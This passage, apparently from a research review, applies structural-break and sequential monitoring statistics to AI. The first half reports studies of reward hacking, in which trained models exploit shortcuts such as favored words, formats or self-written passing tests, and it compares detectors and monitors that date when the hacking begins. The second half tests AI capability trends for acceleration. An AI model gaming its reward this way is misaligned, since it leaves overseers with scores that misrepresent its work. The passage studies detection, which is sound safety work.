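| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

Both abrupt and gradual failures occur in the same model with the same size of bonus. In the HealthBench run with favored words, the break dates from all twelve rules fall within four steps of each other, and the shortcut's share of top answers rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the format run, the dates span 142 steps and the rise from 20% to just 30% took 140, so a single break date would describe that run badly. Raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the pace. The rise was probably slow because the format was hard to produce. When asked for it directly,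 the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other shortcuts.

Onset also tended to come earlier in runs where the shortcut already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. In those runs, rewarding good answers would also have reinforced the shortcut. This pattern comes from only six runs, so it is worth testing on more models.

Whether these runs contain a structural break depends on the equation, as it did for British money demand. In a regression of the clean score on the proxy alone, the intercept falls by up to 0.5 as the shortcut spreads. If the regression also includes the shortcut, the coefficients stay constant because the scoring formula is fixed, but outside the laboratory nobody knows which shortcut to include.

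Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could find the onset without seeing the clean score. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) compares answers from early and late in training, guesses at a shortcut, and narrows down when it spread. They compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on several models, and with simpler monitors that read the trained model's reasoning at 16 fixed steps. The table gives each detector's total error, in training steps, over the runs where it raised an alarm.

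| Detector | Error from onset | Error outside interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor with proxy score | 300 | 255 | 3 |

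The best detector was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs that hacked. The format run, where the onset is least well defined, accounted for 82 of the 120 total steps of error. The evaluation gives no false-alarm rate because it left out the two clean runs, which could have helped to estimate one. The detectors also worked on complete training logs, so like the Chow and Bai–Perron tests, they had data from after the change.

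### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking before a training run began. They trained models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In the main version, the model could write its own tests, and passing them earned the same reward as a correct solution. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

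Their simulator does not represent the model's parameters. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that an attempt is correct, a hack, or something else. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw simulated attempts on the next batch of problems from the stored probabilities.
2. Work out which attempts training would reinforce, given their rewards.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, since a hack rewarded on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

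In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule to ten real reference runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between repeats of the same recipe. Both errors are exactly zero for one recipe, probably because hacking never reached half of attempts and the onset defaulted to the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the update rule is still more accurate.

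The simulator's predictions were useful for choosing the order of training problems. When Deng and colleagues trained real models on four orders selected with the simulator, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

Unlike a break test, SimHack needs no observations from the run being assessed. It does need reference runs in the same environment, with the same problems and loophole, and hacking must occur in those runs for the simulator to learn how it spreads. The simulator therefore cannot reveal a loophole that has not already been exploited in an earlier run.

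### Monitoring as data arrive

During training or deployment, someone has to decide after each new batch of data whether to intervene. Repeating an ordinary test each time causes false alarms to accumulate, as they do in a search for a break date. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, showed that repeatedly testing a growing sample will eventually detect a nonexistent break with probability one. The test divides a sum of errors by the square root of their number, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

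The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up one-step forecast errors. At each date, the researcher predicts the next observation from a regression on all earlier data and divides the error by a factor that allows for the uncertainty of the estimated coefficients. After a break, the errors tend to share a sign, which makes the sum drift. The sum also wanders when there is no break, even though the errors average zero, so the limit for detecting a break widens over time.

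Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, give the monitoring boundary that Chu and colleagues used. With T observations known to be stable, an error standard deviation of σ, and a tolerated false-alarm probability p, the researcher signals a break at time t if the sum of the errors since T exceeds, in either direction,

$$\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\frac{t}{T}\left(\log\frac{t}{T} - 2\log p\right)}$$

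With T = 100 and p = 5%, the limit is about 24σ when monitoring starts and 37σ after another 100 observations. An ordinary 5% test of those 100 errors would use a limit of 19.6σ. In large samples, the chance of any false alarm stays near 5% however long monitoring continues.

Detection is slower as a result. If a series' average shifts by one standard deviation just as monitoring begins, the sum typically takes about 34 observations to reach the limit. If the shift comes 100 observations later, it takes about 46. Otto and Breitung reduce the delay by also summing backward from the latest observation, so that errors from after the break come first and those from before it add less noise. They also note that the standard CUSUM cannot detect a change in slope that leaves the average outcome unchanged, and they offer a version that tracks each coefficient.

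Engineers usually set industrial quality-control charts by a different standard, the average time between false alarms, which makes a false alarm certain eventually (*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*, 2020). This standard suits cases where checking an alarm takes little effort. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies such a chart to language-model output, with an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Accumulating evidence across tokens detected the start of a false statement about 3.4 tokens sooner than judging each token separately.

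### Drift detection in deployed models

Companies that run machine-learning models commonly compare each day's inputs with the training data, which can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of this monitoring on census data without drift. The population stability index, a popular measure that compares the share of cases in each of ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 cases a day. Its customary alarm threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size, but the shares vary widely by chance in small batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which adjusts for sample size, raised an alarm on an average of less than 0.5 days out of 30. Frequent false alarms are therefore avoidable over a month, although the long-run problem that Chu and colleagues identified remains.

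Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied sequential detection to two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays. They simulated monitoring after deployment by running the products on past images at two large NHS trusts in Britain. For each type of finding, they used baseline cases to estimate how likely the AI was to report it, given the patient's age and sex. One CUSUM then accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive report had doubled, and a second CUSUM accumulated evidence that they had halved. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

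Each scan adds the logarithm of a ratio to a running sum. The ratio is the probability of the AI's output if the odds of a positive report had doubled, divided by its probability if nothing had changed. If a patient's expected chance of a positive report is 20%, doubled odds would make it 33%, so a positive report adds 0.51 and a negative one subtracts 0.18. Over many such patients, the sum falls by an average of about 0.04 per scan if the AI is stable and rises by about 0.05 if the odds have doubled.

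Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 series of a stable product for each finding and set the alarm limits so that about 5% of the series would trigger a false alarm. Most findings stayed stable for both products, with few drift signals. The 5% rate applies to each chart separately, so a product with ten findings and two charts per finding would produce about one false signal on average. The results cover only one trust because the platform had deleted the other trust's raw data after 30 days.

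The charts track how often the AI reports a finding, not whether the finding is correct. A change in either the patients or the product could trigger a signal, and a product could become less accurate without triggering one if its missed cases and false positives rose together. The study also checked whether human readers accepted the AI's output, but this is a weaker check if readers rely on the AI too much. Luis and colleagues interpret a rise in acceptance at one trust, over ten sessions in three months, as a possible sign that this was happening.

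## Break tests applied to measures of AI progress

Researchers have also looked for breaks in how fast AI systems improve. These breaks are changes in a trend over time, not failures of a proxy under optimization, so the studies are a better test of the statistical methods than of the analogy with Goodhart's law. Their results still matter because AI forecasts often extrapolate a recent trend.

### Detecting a change of pace

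A break test needs a long series, which single AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rarely provide. The best models soon answer nearly every question, and the scores stop rising. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

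$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The fit places GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on the same scale, even though few benchmarks suit both old and new models. It doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

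Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting a piecewise linear trend with one breakpoint to the models that set a new record when they came out. They estimated the date of the breakpoint and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after it was more than twice the slope before it.

In the first tests, on simulated data, the method detected the change within two to three months when the pace of all models doubled and the noise was moderate. Noise affected the delay more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

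However, the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A sup-F test is designed to have a rate of 5%. The method compares two estimated slopes without accounting for their uncertainty, and searching for the breakpoint makes a large ratio between them more likely. If one in five periods contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend more principled ones from research on time series and sequential testing.

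On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from 2019 to 2022 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024. The paper gives the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the likely cause. But the breakpoint came several months before those models, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already raised the pace.

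The evaluation organization METR had found a similar change. It measures the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's 2025 paper identified a possible acceleration in 2024, when the doubling time of the time horizon fell from seven months to four.

The two results agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to exp(3.69C), so a slope of 0.352 corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months and a slope of 0.689 to one of 3.3 months. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Ho and colleagues fitted this conversion to METR's data and many of the same models appear in both studies.

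### A break in research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) later used a proper break test in *TasteVal*, which measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. They call this skill experimental research taste. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under evaluation proposes experiments and a second, fixed AI model writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the baseline.

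The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Old models are too weak to compare directly with the expert, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with one of three references near its level and linked the references. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn regressed the logarithm of the multiplier on release date for 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. A straight line means a constant doubling time. They searched for a break by computing a Chow statistic at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The standard sup-F table does not apply because release date is itself a trend, so they used a bootstrap with 3,000 artificial series built from the single straight line and its resampled errors.

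The largest statistic was 26.5, at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The same search also covered two other regressions. One replaced the date with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale. The other replaced the compute multiplier with a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how quickly the model reached them.

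| Regression | sup-F | p-value | Doubling before | Doubling after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier on date | 26.5 | < 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) |
| Compute multiplier on ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 points | 4.6 points (3.1–8.8) |
| Performance multiplier on date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months | no significant break |

The ECI regression is a threshold regression because it sorts models by capability instead of by date. If taste had kept a constant relationship to general capability, this regression would show no break even if progress in capability had sped up. The break therefore suggests that taste began to improve faster relative to general capability.

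The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. It fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the draws, at GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and at other nearby releases in most of the rest. The interval for the new doubling time accounts for this uncertainty about the date. With the date fixed, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 4.8 months.

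The median of the new doubling time also stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months whenever they changed the references, dropped models or altered other choices. At least 91% of draws still showed a significant break in every variation except the one that dropped the two newest models, where the share fell to 82%. All these checks still assume that the errors of successive models are independent. Models released weeks apart by the same company may share strengths and weaknesses, which would make a large F more common by chance.

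Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of scale. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only from 0.70 to 1.14. A likely reason is that improvements get harder near the expert's level, so a slightly better score corresponds to many more hours of computing. But with only 17 models, a p-value of 0.12 is weak evidence that final scores did not accelerate.

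### What the break does to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put the post-break rate into two existing forecasting models and describe the results as naive extrapolations. In one of the models, the AI Futures Model, better research taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with the parameters that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set in August 2026, and in 88% when taste doubled every 4.6 ECI points. That change also moved the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

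Kokotajlo's parameters implied about 8 points per doubling. This is within the 95% interval for the post-break rate (3.1 to 8.8), so the new data do not rule out the old assumption. The pre-break rate of 15.7 would move the forecast in the other direction.

The second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, describes when AI could keep improving its own algorithms without further human effort. This requires each ECI point to raise the logarithm of research effort by about 0.154, but reported gains from AI assistance are only about 0.09. Better taste is a second source of growth. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the logarithm of effective experimental computing by ln 2/4.6 = 0.151 per point, compared with 0.044 at the pre-break rate.

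If AI ran all research, the post-break rate would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending.

### A smooth curve can look like a break

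The main objection to such results is that a break test also rejects the null of no break when a trend bends gradually. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves this for trends that grow as t log t or as any power of t above one. For these trends, splitting the sample at any candidate date removes at least a fixed share of the RSS, so the sup-F statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer. For a linear trend, that share shrinks to zero and the statistic stays bounded.

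The theorem concerns large samples, but the effect can be strong in small ones. Suppose the logarithm of some measure is exactly t² at 17 evenly spaced dates. A single straight line leaves an RSS of 7,752. Separate lines for the first eight and last nine points leave 168 and 308. The Chow statistic is then

$$F = \frac{(7752 - 168 - 308)/2}{(168 + 308)/13} \approx 99$$

This figure is almost four times the TasteVal statistic, even though the series it comes from has no break. Noise would lower the figure. The estimated break date is near the middle of the sample because splitting a parabola there gives the best fit.

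The TasteVal analysis does not rule out such a curve. Its artificial series all came from a straight line, so the small p-value is evidence that growth was not constant, but not that it changed suddenly. Jaffe and Sherburn observed that the errors around the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that either a break or a smooth curve would leave.

The most relevant check replaced the two separate lines with one continuous line that changes slope at the break, and it gave a median doubling time of 2.5 months after the break. The acceleration therefore doesn't depend on letting the multiplier jump in December 2025. But the continuous line still puts the whole change of slope at one date, so it can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

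A more direct check would fit a quadratic to the logarithm of the multiplier and compare it with the two separate lines. The quadratic has three coefficients and the lines have four, so the comparison could use an information criterion such as BIC, which penalizes extra coefficients. It would also help to repeat the search as new models come out, because a real break should stay near December 2025, while the best split of a smooth curve should move later as the series grows.

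The distinction matters most for extrapolation, because the doubling time would stay at three months after a break but would keep shrinking on a curve of this kind. Vera-Valdés found that a quadratic trend fit the temperature data from 1970 to 2025 only slightly better than a t log t trend. Extended to 2050, the t log t trend gives warming of 1.96 to 2.16 °C above the pre-industrial level, and the quadratic trend gives 2.18 to 2.38 °C.

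Repeated testing is also a hazard for anyone who updates a trend with each new model, as it is in monitoring training runs. Vera-Valdés tested five temperature datasets for curvature over 432 overlapping periods, each one month longer than the last. Without a correction for the number of tests, the t log t test would have first detected acceleration between 2016 and 2023, depending on the dataset. With the correction, it detected acceleration six to seven and a half years later in three datasets and never in the other two.

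### Break dates and events

A break date close to a famous event can suggest that the event caused the break. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, checked such explanations against placebo dates, which were months without a major milestone. Their data were US patents on AI and Google searches for AI terms, not measures of AI capability. For each month of 2022, they measured how much better two separate models, one for the 12 months before and one for the 12 months after, fitted the data than a single model did.

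Four of the 12 months contained milestones, including the releases of the image generator DALL-E 2 and of ChatGPT. The best split was February 2022, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing, because windows for neighboring months share nearly all their data and the estimated links between patents and searches shifted most around ChatGPT's release. But the result shows how easily a search can favor a date on which nothing notable happened.

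In TasteVal, every candidate break date was the release date of a model, so the break had to coincide with a release. It fell on the release of GPT-5.2, but this is not evidence that GPT-5.2 caused the change.

### Forecasting after a break

A forecaster who accepts that a break happened must decide how much of the older data to keep. This choice can matter more than the test result. The table shows three estimates by Ho and colleagues extended over three years, and what each would mean for time horizons under their conversion formula.

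| Data used | Capability gain per year | Gain in three years | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 0.42 | 1.26 | about 100-fold |
| From 2023 | 0.55 | 1.65 | about 440-fold |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 2.07 | about 2,050-fold |

Older data make an estimate more stable but pull it towards the old regime. In the simplest case, the average of a series shifts by δ, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n₁ observations before the shift and n₂ after it. Averaging all the data gives a smaller expected squared error than using only the recent data if

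$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}$$

With 100 observations from before a break and 4 from after it, forecasts are more accurate on average if they use all the data, provided the shift is smaller than about half a standard deviation. With 25 observations from after the break, the limit falls to 0.22 standard deviations. Break tests also date shifts this small poorly, so failing to find one often does little harm to a forecast.

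Modeling a break can make forecasts worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, give an example using monthly British GDP. Using data from 2019 and 2020, they fitted a simple model that predicts each month's GDP from the previous month's. It described the collapse during the COVID-19 lockdowns very badly but forecast the next 18 months well. When they added indicators for the lockdown shifts, the model fit the past closely but forecast badly.

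Their explanation starts from the equation y = γ + ρ × (previous y), whose long-run average is γ/(1 − ρ). Suppose γ is 2 and ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the average rises from 4 to 8. A model with an indicator that shifts only the intercept can match the new average by raising γ to 4 and leaving ρ at 0.5. But starting from 4, that model predicts 6, 7 and 7.5 for the next three periods, while the true values without noise are 5, 5.75 and about 6.3. The simple model avoids this error because an unmodeled shift pushes its estimate of ρ towards 1, so each forecast stays close to the latest value.

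Castle and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages:

1. Add a step indicator for every possible date (a variable equal to 1 up to that date and 0 afterwards) and keep only those that pass a strict significance test.
2. Multiply each remaining indicator by the previous value of y, add these products to the model, and select again. A significant product means that ρ changed as well as, or instead of, γ.

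Including the products can greatly improve forecasts when ρ has changed. The method also sets no minimum regime length, so unlike a trimmed search, it can consider a shift near the end of the sample.

A simpler defense is to adapt quickly without modeling the break. Hendry and Pretis, in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, explain that sudden shifts in the level of a series usually cause forecast failure, a run of errors much larger than expected from the model's past accuracy. They consider methods that make forecasts more robust after a shift to be helpful but not a complete solution.

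Suppose a series moves from an average of 10 to an average of 13, with noise of standard deviation 1. A forecast that averages 100 old observations and 4 new ones is about 10.1, which is too low by 2.9 on average. Using the latest value as the forecast removes this bias, but the typical error is 1.4, compared with 1 for a forecast of 13, because the latest value includes its own noise.

For a trend, the equivalent is to add the latest change to the latest value, which is even noisier. In TasteVal, GPT-5.4 had a compute multiplier of 0.21, down from 0.28 for the earlier GPT-5.2. This method would have predicted a further decline for OpenAI's next model, during what the break test identified as the period of fastest growth.
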